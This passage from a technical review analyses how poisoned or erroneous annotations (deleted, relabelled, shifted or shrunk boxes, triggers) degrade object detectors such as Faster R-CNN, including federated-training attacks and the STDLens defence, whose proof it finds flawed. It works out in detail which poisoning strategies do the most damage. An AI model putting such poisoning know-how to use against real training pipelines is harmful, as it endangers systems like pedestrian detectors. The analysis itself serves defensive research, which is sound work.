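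A trigger also undermines the modified loss that Yang and colleagues propose for accidentally missing annotations. It treats regions without annotations as unlabelled rather than as background, estimates how much of the background loss comes from real objects and subtracts that amount. The estimate uses the annotated objects as a sample of all objects, which is reasonable when the omissions are random. If every person with the trigger pattern is missing from the sample, the correction contains no information about them.

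### Adding false annotations

Adding an annotation where there is no object has a much weaker effect. Suppose the network can't distinguish between 1,000 candidates on road surfaces, and the attacker's false annotations label three of them "person". With equal weights, the "person" score that minimizes the training loss is 0.003. If the program samples background at w = 0.04, the score rises to 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.04 × 0.997) = 0.07, still far below any usual threshold.

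Deleting annotations and adding false ones have different effects because people are rare in images and background is plentiful. An attacker can delete the annotations for a large share of the people but can label only a tiny share of the background as people. The detector therefore learns to report objects that don't exist only if the falsely annotated regions share a feature that is rare elsewhere, such as a trigger.

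### Changing class labels

When the attacker changes a share q of the "person" labels to "potted plant", the two classes divide the probability. The average loss is

−(1 − q) log p(person) − q log p(potted plant)

Since the two probabilities can add up to at most 1, the loss is lowest at p(person) = 1 − q and p(potted plant) = q. At q = 0.2, the scores are 0.8 for person and 0.2 for potted plant. The detector's top prediction changes from person to potted plant once the attacker has changed more than half of the labels.

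When an attacker changes an object's class label, the old and new labels both mark an object, so the weight of the background doesn't affect the score. Relabelling 50% of the annotations lowers the score to 0.5 in the second stage of Faster R-CNN, no matter how the program samples the background. In the first stage, an attacker would have to delete 96% of the annotations to lower the score to 0.5.

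If the attacker relabels people at random across several classes instead of using a single target class, the detector can miss those people rather than report a wrong object. Suppose that 60% of the people receive false labels, spread evenly over three classes. The scores are then 0.4 for "person" and 0.2 for each false class. None passes a threshold of 0.5, so the detector displays no box.

A detector still predicts the boxes of relabelled objects as long as it matches candidates to annotations by overlap, as Faster R-CNN does, and some class scores above the display threshold. With this matching, the same candidates count as objects, and the box error still compares them with a correct box. Fast R-CNN predicts a separate box for each class, so the boxes of people relabelled as "potted plant" train the box prediction for that class. If the detector later calls a pedestrian a potted plant,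 it has learned from pedestrians where to put the box. DETR may pair a relabelled annotation with a different prediction, but it still compares that prediction with a correct box.

The damage to the target class depends on how the false detections rank. At q = 0.2, pedestrians receive "potted plant" scores of about 0.2, lower than those of most real plants, so the AP for plants should hardly change. At q = 1, pedestrians score as high as the plants. In a test set with 1,000 people and 100 plants, about 9% of the "potted plant" detections would then be correct. An attacker who wants to avoid this could choose a target class that is already common.

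### Disappearance as misclassification

The formulas for deletion and relabelling have the same form. If "background" is treated as another class, deleting a person's annotation changes the label from "person" to "background". Most detectors either have an explicit output for background or treat a box as background when all its class scores are low. Under the standard classification loss, making an object disappear is therefore a special case of misclassifying it. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) state this equivalence for backdoor attacks in *BadDet+*.

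The equivalence covers only the classification loss, because a relabelled pedestrian, unlike a deleted one, still trains the box prediction and counts as an object in the first stage. The weights also differ. Dunnett and colleagues argue that disappearance is the harder backdoor to create because detectors make vast numbers of background predictions, which dilute the contribution of the poisoned objects. They offer this to explain their results but don't test it separately. In the formula for s, such dilution corresponds to a w below 1.

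They also suggest why a detector may report both the false class and the true class for the same object, a frequent failure in their tests. Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a one-stage detector, match several predictions to each object. This spreads the loss across overlapping boxes, some of which may keep the true class. DINO matches each object with a single prediction, which concentrates the loss. The type of loss could also contribute. Focal loss gives little weight to a prediction that already has a low score for the true class, while ordinary cross-entropy keeps lowering that score.

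If the trigger appears on every relabelled object and no others, the derivation shows that the loss is lowest when the true class scores zero on objects with the trigger. If the detector still outputs a "person" box for such an object, then either training stopped before reaching the lowest loss or the candidate box didn't fit the object well.

### Conflicting boxes

Box poisoning leaves the class label unchanged but gives the box loss conflicting targets. Suppose the correct left edge of a pedestrian's box is at a, but a share q of the annotations put it at b. A squared loss is lowest at the mean, (1 − q)a + qb. An absolute loss, which grows in proportion to the error, is lowest at the median, which is the correct position a when q is below one half.

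For a pedestrian 100 pixels wide, with 20% of the boxes moved 30 pixels to the right:

- Squared loss shifts the learned box by 6 pixels, for an IoU of 0.89 with the correct box.
- Absolute loss leaves the learned box where it was.
- If half of the moved boxes go left instead, the mean is correct as well, because the errors cancel.
- If the attacker moves every box 30 pixels to the right, both losses learn the full shift, and the IoU falls to 0.54.

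Random errors around the correct position therefore do little harm even when they affect every box, while a consistent shift does not cancel out. *Narrowing the Gap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also found that random changes to the edges reduce Faster R-CNN's accuracy less at a loose IoU threshold than at a strict one. During training, the loss against the correct boxes stayed below the loss against the noisy ones, and both kept falling. Wang, Gao and colleagues inferred that the noise was hard for the detectors to memorise, which supports the assumption behind the averages.

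Shrinking doesn't cancel in this way, because every false box is too small. Suppose the attacker shrinks 20% of the boxes to a tenth of their correct width and height, around the same centre. The mean width and height are then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the correct ones. A predicted box of this size, with the same centre, lies entirely inside the correct box, so their IoU is 0.82² = 0.67, and the detection still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

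That result assumes a squared loss on the side lengths themselves. Ren and colleagues use the logarithm of the width and height relative to the anchor, which gives very small boxes more influence. Their box loss, which is squared only for small errors, is called "smooth L1". Wang and colleagues list absolute losses and losses based on IoU among the alternatives in use. The choice changes the answer considerably:

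| Box loss | Learned side, as a share of the correct side | IoU with the correct box |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, on side lengths | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Squared, on logarithms | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Smooth L1, on logarithms | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Absolute, on either | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − IoU | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smooth L1 row applies when the loss switches from squared to linear at an error of 1 and the program doesn't rescale the box numbers. Only the squared loss on logarithms produces a box that fails at the 0.5 threshold.

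### How a false box changes the matching

All these averages hold only if a candidate on the pedestrian still matches the annotation when the annotated box is wrong. Large errors prevent that match. For example, a correct box of 100 by 200 pixels and a shrunken one of 10 by 20 have an IoU of 200 / 20,000 = 0.01. A proposal that fits the pedestrian perfectly then no longer matches the annotation, so the second stage treats it as background or, with Girshick's lower limit, leaves it out. Either way, the box loss never compares that proposal with the tiny box.

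In *Breast Mass Detection with Faster R-CNN*, Famouri, Morra and colleagues (2021) describe how accidental errors in box coordinates become errors in the object and background labels, because training uses the boxes to decide which candidates contain a mass. They enlarged the boxes around masses in mammograms, up to six times the original size, and kept the class labels correct. More candidates counted as masses when the boxes grew, probably because candidates with mostly healthy tissue were included. They also note that an anchor can switch between object and background, or change from ignored to either one.

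For a sideways shift, the thresholds of Faster R-CNN determine what happens to a candidate that fits the real object exactly:

| Shift, as a share of the box's width | IoU with the false box | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Above 0.7 | Object, with a false box | Object, with a false box |
| 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Ignored | Object, with a false box |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Ignored | Background |
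| 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Background | Background |
| Above 0.82 | Below 0.1 | Background | Background or unused |

The first stage has an exception, because an annotation's best-fitting anchor counts as "object" even if the fit is poor. When a tiny box lies completely inside several anchors of equal area, they all have the same IoU with it and can tie for the best match. One of them may fit the real pedestrian well. That anchor then keeps its "object" label, with the tiny box as its target, and the averages still apply to it.

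Small errors in a box annotation change where the detector puts a box, and large errors also change whether it detects the object there. A large displacement has the same effect on the classification loss as deleting the correct annotation and adding a false one somewhere else, even though the annotation still records a person.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ODSCAN*, make the corresponding observation about a trained detector. Their method for finding backdoors has to deal with triggers that seem to move a box. An SSD model produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a small image, almost all of which it classifies as background and never displays. When a box seems to move, the detector has usually reclassified the original box as background and raised another, previously invisible box to an object. They express the attack as two conditions on the output for an image with a trigger:

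(correct box, victim class) is absent, and (new box, target class) is present

To displace a box, the attack uses the victim class as the target class and puts the new box elsewhere. To misclassify an object, it keeps the correct box and changes only the class. Disappearance needs only the first condition. To check that a suitable box is normally available, 100 random boxes were drawn on an image and each was compared with the closest box that the model already produced. Most of these pairs had an IoU above 0.5.

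Together with the formula for deletion, this predicts the effect of large displacements. If 20% of the boxes move to the same relative position, such as one full width to the right, the correct position should score 0.8 and the false one 0.2 with equal weights, so the detector still displays the correct box. If all the boxes move there, it displays only the false one. If all the boxes move to different, random places, no place gets enough "person" labels for its score to pass the threshold, so the pedestrian should disappear, although every annotation still has the right class.

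However, neither the averages nor the matching predicts severe damage at q = 0.2, whereas Chow and colleagues found box poisoning the most harmful of the three attacks when 20 of 100 federated clients were malicious. Their attack shrinks boxes "by a factor of 0.10", which may refer to the sides or the area. The squared loss on logarithms shows how shrinking could push the IoU below 0.5, but Faster R-CNN uses a different loss. Federated training also departs from the first assumption. A malicious client trains only on false boxes before the server averages the models, and averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't necessarily produce the same detector as training one network on all the data.

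## Annotation errors without an attacker

Tired or careless annotators also leave out objects, misplace boxes and choose wrong class names. Their mistakes take the same forms as the attacks, so studying them shows how much damage such errors do without an attacker. It also tests the previous section's prediction that scattered errors do little harm and consistent errors do a lot.

### How many annotations are wrong

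*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) rejects COCO, PASCAL VOC and the driving-scene dataset KITTI as clean test data because they contain too many errors. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowdworkers reannotate four datasets, including COCO's 5,000 validation images, to measure how many errors there were. The workers marked every object they could see, even doubtful ones, and drew a box around each. At least 11 people then chose each object's class.

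The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original annotations. The loose count includes every object for which at least half of the answers agreed on the class. The strict count requires 80% agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels.

| Dataset | Count | Missing | Misplaced | Misnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Loose | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| COCO | Strict | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
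| KITTI | Loose | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI | Strict | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| PASCAL VOC | Loose | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| PASCAL VOC | Strict | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | Loose | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | Strict | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Penquitt and colleagues call missing objects the main source of error in all four datasets. This holds for the loose count, but in the strict count misplaced boxes outnumber missing objects in every dataset except Cityscapes. Many of the missing objects are small or are in groups and regions that the original annotators deliberately skipped. Wrong class labels are rare but may be more common than the figures in the table, since experts who checked a sample found serious class errors in 1.4 to 3.9% of the original annotations.

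The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. An earlier audit, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), covered only pedestrians, in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian annotations. It found between 42 and 683 overlooked pedestrians, depending on the minimum size, the agreement required and whether it counted the "don't care" regions, which KITTI's annotators had marked as containing unlabelled objects. Its headline figure, that at least 18% of the pedestrian annotations are missing or inaccurate, is based on 206 errors among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall. With a minimum of 40 pixels, its counts give 129 errors, or about 13%.

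### Adding random errors

Audits count annotation errors but don't measure how each kind affects a detector. To measure this, researchers falsify some of a dataset's annotations at random and train a detector on the result. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use detectors that developers have since replaced.

Chadwick and Newman trained a small SSD-style detector on 5,985 KITTI images. With the original annotations, it reached an AP of 0.629 for cars.

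| Error added | AP at 25% | AP at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Shifted and resized boxes | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Extra boxes | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| All class labels in an image changed | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| Missing, extra and shifted boxes together | 0.457 | 0.317 |

They warn that the rows are hard to compare because the percentages refer to different things. A 50% rate of missing boxes removes the boxes of half the objects, while a 50% rate of extra boxes adds one false box to every second image. Since KITTI has about five annotated objects per image, that is about one false annotation for every ten real ones. The scores for extra boxes also rise as the rate goes from 25% to 50%, which is hard to explain as an effect of the errors. Each setting has only one score, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

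AP fell by 18% when half of the boxes were missing. The derivation for random deletion predicted no fall, but it assumed unlimited data, and this detector had only half of its examples left. The larger loss from changed class labels is less surprising, because the program always replaced a class with the next one on the list. Every relabelled car therefore got the same false class, as in class-label poisoning.

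Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, ran a similar test on COCO. Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 mAP on the original annotations. With errors at a rate of 20%, it scored:

- 35.0 with random class labels
- 35.4 with misplaced boxes
- 36.1 with missing annotations
- 36.5 with extra boxes
- 26.6 with all four at once

Together, the four errors caused a loss of 10.8 points, more than the 6.6-point sum of their separate losses. At a rate of 5%, the combined loss was about equal to the sum. Ryoo and colleagues also saw confidence scores fall in ways that mAP didn't fully reflect, as expected from the derivations.

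They then trained several detectors on all four errors together:

| Detector | No added errors | 20% of each | 40% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 26.6 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on its hardest examples | 37.7 | 25.3 | 0.3 |
| RetinaNet (one-stage) | 36.5 | 27.6 | 1.8 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | 36.5 | 29.7 | 9.0 |
| ATSS (one-stage) | 39.4 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| DINO (transformer) | 49.0 | 36.5 | 15.5 |

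Compounding errors help explain the collapse at 40%. If the errors occur independently, a real object has only a 22% chance (0.6³) of keeping its annotation with the correct box and class. At 20%, about half of the objects still do.

Training on the hardest examples helps slightly on clean data but hurts on false annotations, because they tend to have a high loss and so the program selects them. Ryoo and colleagues conclude that newer detectors tolerate errors better. DINO does have the highest score in every column, but at 20% it lost a quarter of its original score, while FCOS lost less than a fifth.

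### Which error does the most damage

Studies disagree about which annotation errors do the most harm. Ryoo and colleagues found wrong class labels the most harmful. *FMG-Det* (2025), which proposes a training method for inaccurate boxes, cites earlier work in which box errors had a much greater impact than class errors. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports that the two had a comparable impact on KITTI.

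Most of the disagreement probably comes from measuring class noise and box noise in different units. In *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), 40% class noise means that 40% of the objects get a random wrong class, while 40% box noise means that each coordinate of every box moves by a random amount of up to 40% of the box's width or height. The class noise lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 78.2 to 69.3, and the box noise lowered it to 59.3.

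In the same experiment, 20% box noise lowered the score by only 2.7 points, but 40% lowered it by 18.9. The matching thresholds may explain the larger drop. At 40%, the average IoU between a false box and the correct one was 0.45, below the 0.5 that Faster R-CNN's second stage requires for a match.

Object size also matters. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used aerial images in which the average object is 12.7 pixels across. Missing and extra annotations lowered an FCOS detector's mAP by less than 2 points even at a rate of 60%, although its mAP was only about 16 to begin with. Box noise of 30%, which moves the box of an average-sized object by at most about four pixels, cut mAP nearly in half.

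Their results for wrong class labels show how an average can hide damage to a few classes. With 40% of the labels changed at random, the FCOS detector's AP for vehicles, the most common class, fell from 24.5 to 24.2, while its AP for swimming pools fell from 4.7 to zero. When 40% of the objects in a very common class get random labels, the mislabeled objects can outnumber the real examples in a rare class. This is the same harm to the target class described in the previous section. Zhu and colleagues caution that scores for the rarest classes were close to random from the start. Faster R-CNN's AP for swimming pools also fell much less, from 17.1 to 15.2.

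### Errors that follow a pattern

Random annotation errors are spread over all classes and are mostly inconsistent with one another. An attacker can introduce errors that are concentrated on one class and consistent with one another. Few of the experiments with accidental errors test either concentrated or consistent errors.

*Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (Koksal, Ince and Alatan, 2020) gives the best comparison of scattered and consistent omissions. The training data were frames from thermal videos of drones. One version lacked annotations in a random 25% of the frames. Another lacked them in 25 consecutive frames out of every 100, which is closer to how people and tracking software lose track of an object. Koksal and colleagues measured the share of drones detected with an IoU above 0.5, first at a fixed confidence threshold and then with the threshold adjusted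 so that every detector raised 2.4 false alarms per minute.

| Missing annotations | Drones found, fixed threshold | Drones found, equal false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 25%, random frames | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| 25%, consecutive frames | 83.2% | 90.8% |
| 50%, consecutive frames | 34.7% | 56.0% |

Omitting annotations at random mainly lowered the detector's confidence scores, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered almost all the lost detections. Omitting the same share of annotations in consecutive frames did damage that a lower threshold did not undo. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so after a random omission the training data still contains nearly the same view, with its annotation, in the next frame. A run of omissions removes every annotated example of the drone's pose, and the detector learns that pose only as background.

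Box errors that all go in the same direction don't average out, so the detector learns to reproduce them. In *Counting Canola*, Andvaag, Krys and colleagues (2024) trained a detector of crop seedlings on boxes whose sides they had moved outward by random amounts, and it learned to predict enlarged boxes.

KITTI may contain a natural case of consistent omission. In the 2026 audit by Penquitt and colleagues, a YOLOv8 detector trained on KITTI's original annotations scored 74.7 against those annotations but only 26.7 against the corrected ones. RT-DETR, a transformer, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. On COCO, both lost only about 4 or 5 points. The additional objects in KITTI could be detected, since Grounding DINO, a detector that takes class names as text and had no training on KITTI, scored 29.2 against the original annotations and 39.4 against the corrected ones. The trained detectors probably learned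 to leave out what KITTI's annotators had left out, which could not be seen when the test annotations had the same gaps.

Honest annotators can also produce errors that are skewed in one direction, so a skewed set of boxes is weak evidence of sabotage. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes box errors to fatigue and ties them to the individual annotator rather than to the image. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that the same errors persist across iterations when no one systematically reviews the annotations, and that badly synchronised sensors make annotations drift. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimated such errors in driving datasets. Adding errors of the estimated size to one benchmark's test annotations lowered a detector's scores by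 more than the margin that had put it in first place.

None of these experiments concentrates the errors on one class. In a test with 20% random errors, about 80% of every class's annotations remain correct. An attacker who deleted every annotation of a class that makes up 1% of COCO's 800,000 training annotations would delete 8,000 annotations. If the strict rate from the validation images also holds for the training images, annotators have already left out about 58,000 objects by accident. The attack would add little to the dataset's overall error rate, but it would leave the detector without any correct examples of that class.

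### Training methods that tolerate errors

Several training methods reduce the harm from accidental annotation errors. Most use the fact that a network's loss is higher on false annotations than on correct ones until it memorises the false ones.

Co-teaching, a method from image classification, trains two networks at once. Each network ranks the examples in a batch by loss, and the other learns only from those with a low loss. The share of discarded examples rises gradually to the estimated share of false labels. In object detection, discarding a whole image would waste its correct annotations, so Chadwick and Newman select individual objects. They also rank the losses for objects, background and boxes separately, because with a single ranking the two networks could discard every object and learn to predict only background.

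With missing, extra and shifted boxes at 50%, this method raised AP for cars from 0.317 to 0.605, whereas ordinary co-teaching reached 0.368. The gain was much smaller on errors that weren't simulated. When an existing detector annotated the 17,553 training images, the method raised AP on hand-labelled test images from 0.302 to 0.327. One reason could be that a detector's mistakes follow a pattern, which a new network learns as easily as correct annotations. The hand-labelled images also contained many very small objects, which kept every score low.

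Li and colleagues correct the annotations during training instead of discarding them. Their method moves each box until two classifiers agree on its contents and neither classifies it as background, then blends the given class label with the classifiers' predictions. With 60% class noise and 40% box noise on PASCAL VOC, the method raised mAP from 45.9 to 64.5, well below the 78.2 achieved with clean data.

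A method designed for one kind of annotation error can reduce accuracy when other kinds are present. When Ryoo and colleagues applied a method for inaccurate boxes to their mixture of four kinds of error at 20%, mAP fell from 26.6 to 24.7.

More recently, the approach has been applied to training on annotations written by large vision-language models. Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, used it with two YOLOv5 networks and raised mAP on KITTI from 31.1 to 46.6. Replacing a quarter of the machine-made annotations with correct ones raised mAP further, to 77.8, a larger gain than the filtering produced. The filter works only on candidates that match an annotation, so it can drop a false box but can't restore an object whose annotation is missing. It therefore offers no direct protection against existence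 poisoning by deletion.

All methods that rank examples by loss are weak against class-wide poisoning, because they rely on false labels being in the minority. If an attacker falsifies a scattered 20% of the pedestrian labels, co-teaching could well filter out much of the damage. But if the attacker falsifies 90% of them, the false labels have the low loss, and the program discards the remaining correct ones as mistakes.

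## Poisoning a whole object class in federated training

In federated learning, an attacker can falsify every annotation of the victim class on the clients they control. Each of these clients then trains its copy of the detector without any correct examples of that class until the server averages that copy with the other clients' copies.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage remains after averaging. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites work showing that dirty-label poisoning can be largely ineffective because honest clients dilute it. The experiments on detectors found considerable damage, at least when the server averages the updates without checking them. That assumption is realistic, since plain averaging is the only aggregation rule that federated applications use in practice, according to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), a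 study of malicious clients.

### Three attacks at three levels of compromise

Chow and Liu analysed whether their attacks are feasible and how much timing and the availability of malicious clients affect them. Their released code covers only Faster R-CNN, with support for YOLOv3 and SSD planned. The detailed figures come from Chow and colleagues, who ran the same attacks to test their defence, STDLens.

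Each of 100 clients holds an equal, random share of the training images. In each of 200 rounds, the server draws ten clients at random, so a client takes part about 20 times. The detector is Faster R-CNN. The victim class is "person", and the target class in class-label poisoning is "potted plant". The second dataset, INRIA Person, has annotations only for people, which rules out class-label poisoning.

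Because the parts are equal, the share of malicious clients is roughly the share of "person" annotations that are false. The table gives the AP for "person", in per cent, without a defence.

| Attack and dataset | No attack | 5 malicious clients | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-label poisoning, PASCAL VOC | 52.43 | 45.35 | 39.69 | 38.22 |
| Box poisoning, PASCAL VOC | 52.43 | 35.76 | 23.49 | 18.06 |
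| Existence poisoning, PASCAL VOC | 52.43 | 45.02 | 41.61 | 37.61 |
| Box poisoning, INRIA | 63.49 | 45.03 | 32.51 | 28.73 |
| Existence poisoning, INRIA | 63.49 | 61.05 | 53.91 | 50.18 |

On PASCAL VOC, five malicious clients did about half as much damage as twenty. With five among 100, about 58% of the rounds included only honest clients, but those rounds didn't undo the harm.

The attacks were also fairly selective. With 20 malicious clients, the AP for "car" fell from 74.12 to between 71.59 and 72.82. Chow and colleagues don't give the AP for potted plants, the class whose detection the relabelled pedestrians are most likely to harm. The largest fall for "person", 34 points, lowers the mAP over PASCAL VOC's 20 classes by only 1.7 points.

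These figures are not precise to two decimal places, because each setting has only one score and the AP for "person" swung widely during training under class-label poisoning. In a later test, the malicious clients behaved honestly 5% of the time, which should have weakened the attack slightly, but the AP was 31.83, more than six points lower than under the full attack. Differences of that size may be chance, so class-label and existence poisoning can't be ranked on this evidence. Box poisoning's lead is larger and appears on both datasets.

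### Why federated training may make the attacks stronger

Removing a similar share of annotations did much less harm in ordinary, centralised training. In tests by Chadwick and Newman and by Ryoo and colleagues, removing 20 to 25% of the annotations at random lowered the score by only 3 to 6%. In the federated test, deleting about 20% of the "person" annotations lowered the AP by 28%, though the datasets and detectors differed.

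A likely reason, though nobody has tested it on detectors, is that a malicious client makes many small updates in the same direction before any honest annotation can counteract them. In centralised training, correct and false annotations alternate, and each limits the effect of the other. A malicious client also has more to change than an honest one, because its annotations contradict most of what the shared detector has learned about people. The detector already finds many of the people at the start of a round, so an honest client makes only small corrections.

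One comparison in Chow and colleagues' data fits this explanation. AP fell to 46.01 when 20 clients each relabelled people in 60% of their images, which poisoned 12% of all images. It fell further, to 39.69, when ten clients relabelled people in all of their images, although this poisoned only 10% of the total. Concentrating the false labels on fewer clients seems to have made them more harmful, but the difference is about six points and could also be chance.

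### Why box poisoning did the most harm

In these experiments, Chow and colleagues shrank the boxes "by a factor of 0.10". Neither their paper nor the description of the 2021 code explains the phrase, which could mean any of these:

- Each side shrinks to a tenth of its length, for an IoU of 0.01 with the correct box.
- The area shrinks to a tenth, for an IoU of 0.10.
- Each side becomes 10% shorter, for an IoU of 0.81.

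The results practically rule out the last reading, because if a detector copied such boxes perfectly, its predictions would still meet PASCAL VOC's IoU threshold of 0.5 and it would lose no AP. Under either of the other readings, the errors in the false boxes are large and always in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

That alone doesn't explain the damage, because the earlier calculation for centralised training with Faster R-CNN's loss gave an IoU of about 0.61, which still counts as correct.

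Averaging the clients' models could let false boxes influence the global model even if the clients use a loss that limits the influence of outliers, such as smooth L1. Such a loss limits their influence only if the same training run includes both correct and false boxes, and in federated training each client has only one kind. Suppose every client trains until its predicted boxes match its own annotations, and the clients' networks differ only in the last layer, which is linear. Averaging the weights then averages the outputs, regardless of which loss the clients used.

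Faster R-CNN predicts a box's size as a logarithmic correction to a candidate box. If the candidate fits a person exactly, an honest client learns a correction of 0, and a malicious client learns ln 0.1 = −2.30. With eight honest clients and two malicious ones, the average correction is −0.46. The predicted box's sides are then e^(−0.46) = 0.63 of the correct length, and its IoU with the correct box is 0.63² = 0.40.

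The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of malicious clients. It also shows how often each number occurs when the server draws ten clients from 100, of which 20 are malicious.

| Malicious clients among the ten | Share of rounds | Predicted side, as a share of the correct side | IoU with the correct box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 31.8% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
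| 3 | 20.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 6 or more | 0.4% | 0.25 or less | 0.06 or less |

In about 64% of rounds, at least two of the ten clients are malicious, and the box falls below the 0.5 threshold. A real detector's boxes are already imperfect, so a single malicious client could push many of them below the threshold.

Scores tolerate averaging better than boxes because a score only has to stay above a threshold, while a box has to be accurate. If eight honest clients train the raw output for "person" to +5 and two malicious ones train it to −5, the average is +3. That corresponds to a score of 0.95, so the detector still finds the person. This difference between scores and boxes would explain why box poisoning did more harm than the other two attacks.

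The calculation is rough because real clients train for a limited time and change every layer. If the attack shrank each box's area to a tenth, rather than each side, two malicious clients would leave an IoU of 0.63. Also, a tiny box trains a well-fitting anchor only when that anchor ties for the best match, as explained in the section on the training loss.

Otherwise, when a candidate fits a person well, the malicious clients' training treats it as background, much as if the annotation were missing. Box poisoning would then do much of the same damage as existence poisoning. A few example images that the researchers selected are weak evidence of this. In them, the box-poisoned detector gives people confidences of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.98 or 0.99 when STDLens protects the training.

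Training a detector centrally on the same poisoned annotations would be a good test of whether averaging is the cause. If it is, most of box poisoning's advantage should disappear.

### How STDLens looks for malicious clients

STDLens looks for clients whose changes to the model are unusual for one class and stay similar over time. By default, it runs every tenth round, before the server averages that round's updates. The supplement by Chow and colleagues gives the procedure:

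1. The server subtracts the weights that each client returned from the weights it had sent out, and divides by the learning rate. The result approximates the client's gradient, the direction in which its data pushed the model.
2. For each class, the server keeps only the part of the gradient that belongs to that class in the output layer, where the signal is strongest. It rescales these numbers and uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to reduce each update to a point in two dimensions.
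3. The server looks for classes whose points form two clusters. Without poisoning, a class should have one dense cluster.
4. For a suspicious class, the server measures how far each client's point moves from one participation to the next. It adds this distance as a third coordinate and divides the points into two clusters again. The cluster whose clients move less on average is the suspicious one.
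5. The server expels clients in the suspicious cluster unless their points lie in an uncertain zone between the clusters. Clients in that zone go on a watchlist, and the server expels those that land there repeatedly.

The published pseudocode ends the third step with a plot, and gives no numerical rule for deciding whether a class has two clusters.

The distance in the fourth step is the average size of a client's moves from one round to the next, where the size of a move is its horizontal change plus its vertical change. For example, if a malicious client's points in three rounds are (1, 2), (1.2, 2.1) and (1.1, 1.9), both moves have size 0.3, so the average is 0.3. An honest client with points at (−2, 1), (0.5, −1.5) and (−1, 2) has an average of 5. In Chow and colleagues' data, malicious clients had clearly lower values than honest ones. This is probably because the averaged detector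 keeps returning to the correct answer, so a malicious client has to make the same large correction every round. An honest client's corrections are small and depend more on chance.

To define the uncertain zone, STDLens treats each cluster as a normal distribution. At the default confidence of 99%, it sets a boundary three standard deviations from each cluster's mean, and the zone lies between the two boundaries.

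With STDLens, the AP for "person" on PASCAL VOC stayed between 51.95 and 52.41 in all nine settings in the first table, compared with 52.43 without an attack. On INRIA, it was between 61.25 and 62.01, which is 1.5 to 2.2 points below the score without an attack. STDLens raised the AP by less than a point against existence poisoning by five clients on INRIA.

Chow and colleagues report that STDLens had found all 20 malicious clients by round 30 under class-label and existence poisoning and by round 20 under box poisoning, without expelling an honest client. The round-20 result is surprisingly good, because the server can't judge a client that hasn't participated yet, and about two of the 20 malicious clients should not have been selected by then. Either all 20 had been selected by chance, or the count covers only clients that had already participated.

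### The separability theorem

Chow and colleagues support the use of clusters with a theorem. Let m be the share of poisoned updates, and let φ² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest updates and of the poisoned ones in any direction. The theorem applies if the means of the two groups, μ_H and μ_P, are far enough apart:

‖μ_H − μ_P‖² ≥ 6φ² / m

The server then measures how far each update lies from the overall mean along the direction in which the updates vary most. According to the theorem, there is a cutoff with less than a fraction m of the honest updates beyond it and less than a fraction m of the poisoned updates within it.

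At m = 0.2, the means must be at least 5.5φ apart. At m = 0.05, the minimum distance rises to 11φ, so the theorem requires more separation when the group of attackers is smaller.

The guarantee is also weak. With 80 honest and 20 poisoned updates, a server that expelled every client beyond the cutoff could remove nearly 16 honest clients and as few as 16 or 17 malicious ones.

There is a mistake in the published proof. One step subtracts a positive amount from φ/√m and concludes that the result is greater than φ/√m. The argument can be repaired for m up to about 0.05, but at m = 0.2, the default in the experiments, the theorem is false. A counterexample in one dimension, with φ = 1 and positions measured from the overall mean, shows this:

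| Group | 21% of its updates | Other 79% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −3.04 | −0.58 | −1.10 |
| Poisoned | 2.44 | 4.90 | 4.38 |

Both groups have a variance of 1, and their means are 5.48 apart, as the theorem requires. A cutoff below 3.04 leaves 21% of the honest updates beyond it, and a cutoff of 3.04 or more leaves at least 21% of the poisoned updates within it, so no cutoff keeps both shares below 20%.

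The error doesn't invalidate the experiments, because STDLens clusters the updates and checks each client's consistency instead of applying this cutoff. But it means the defence has no general guarantee at the level of compromise that Chow and colleagues tested most, where the evidence for separation comes from the clusters they observed.
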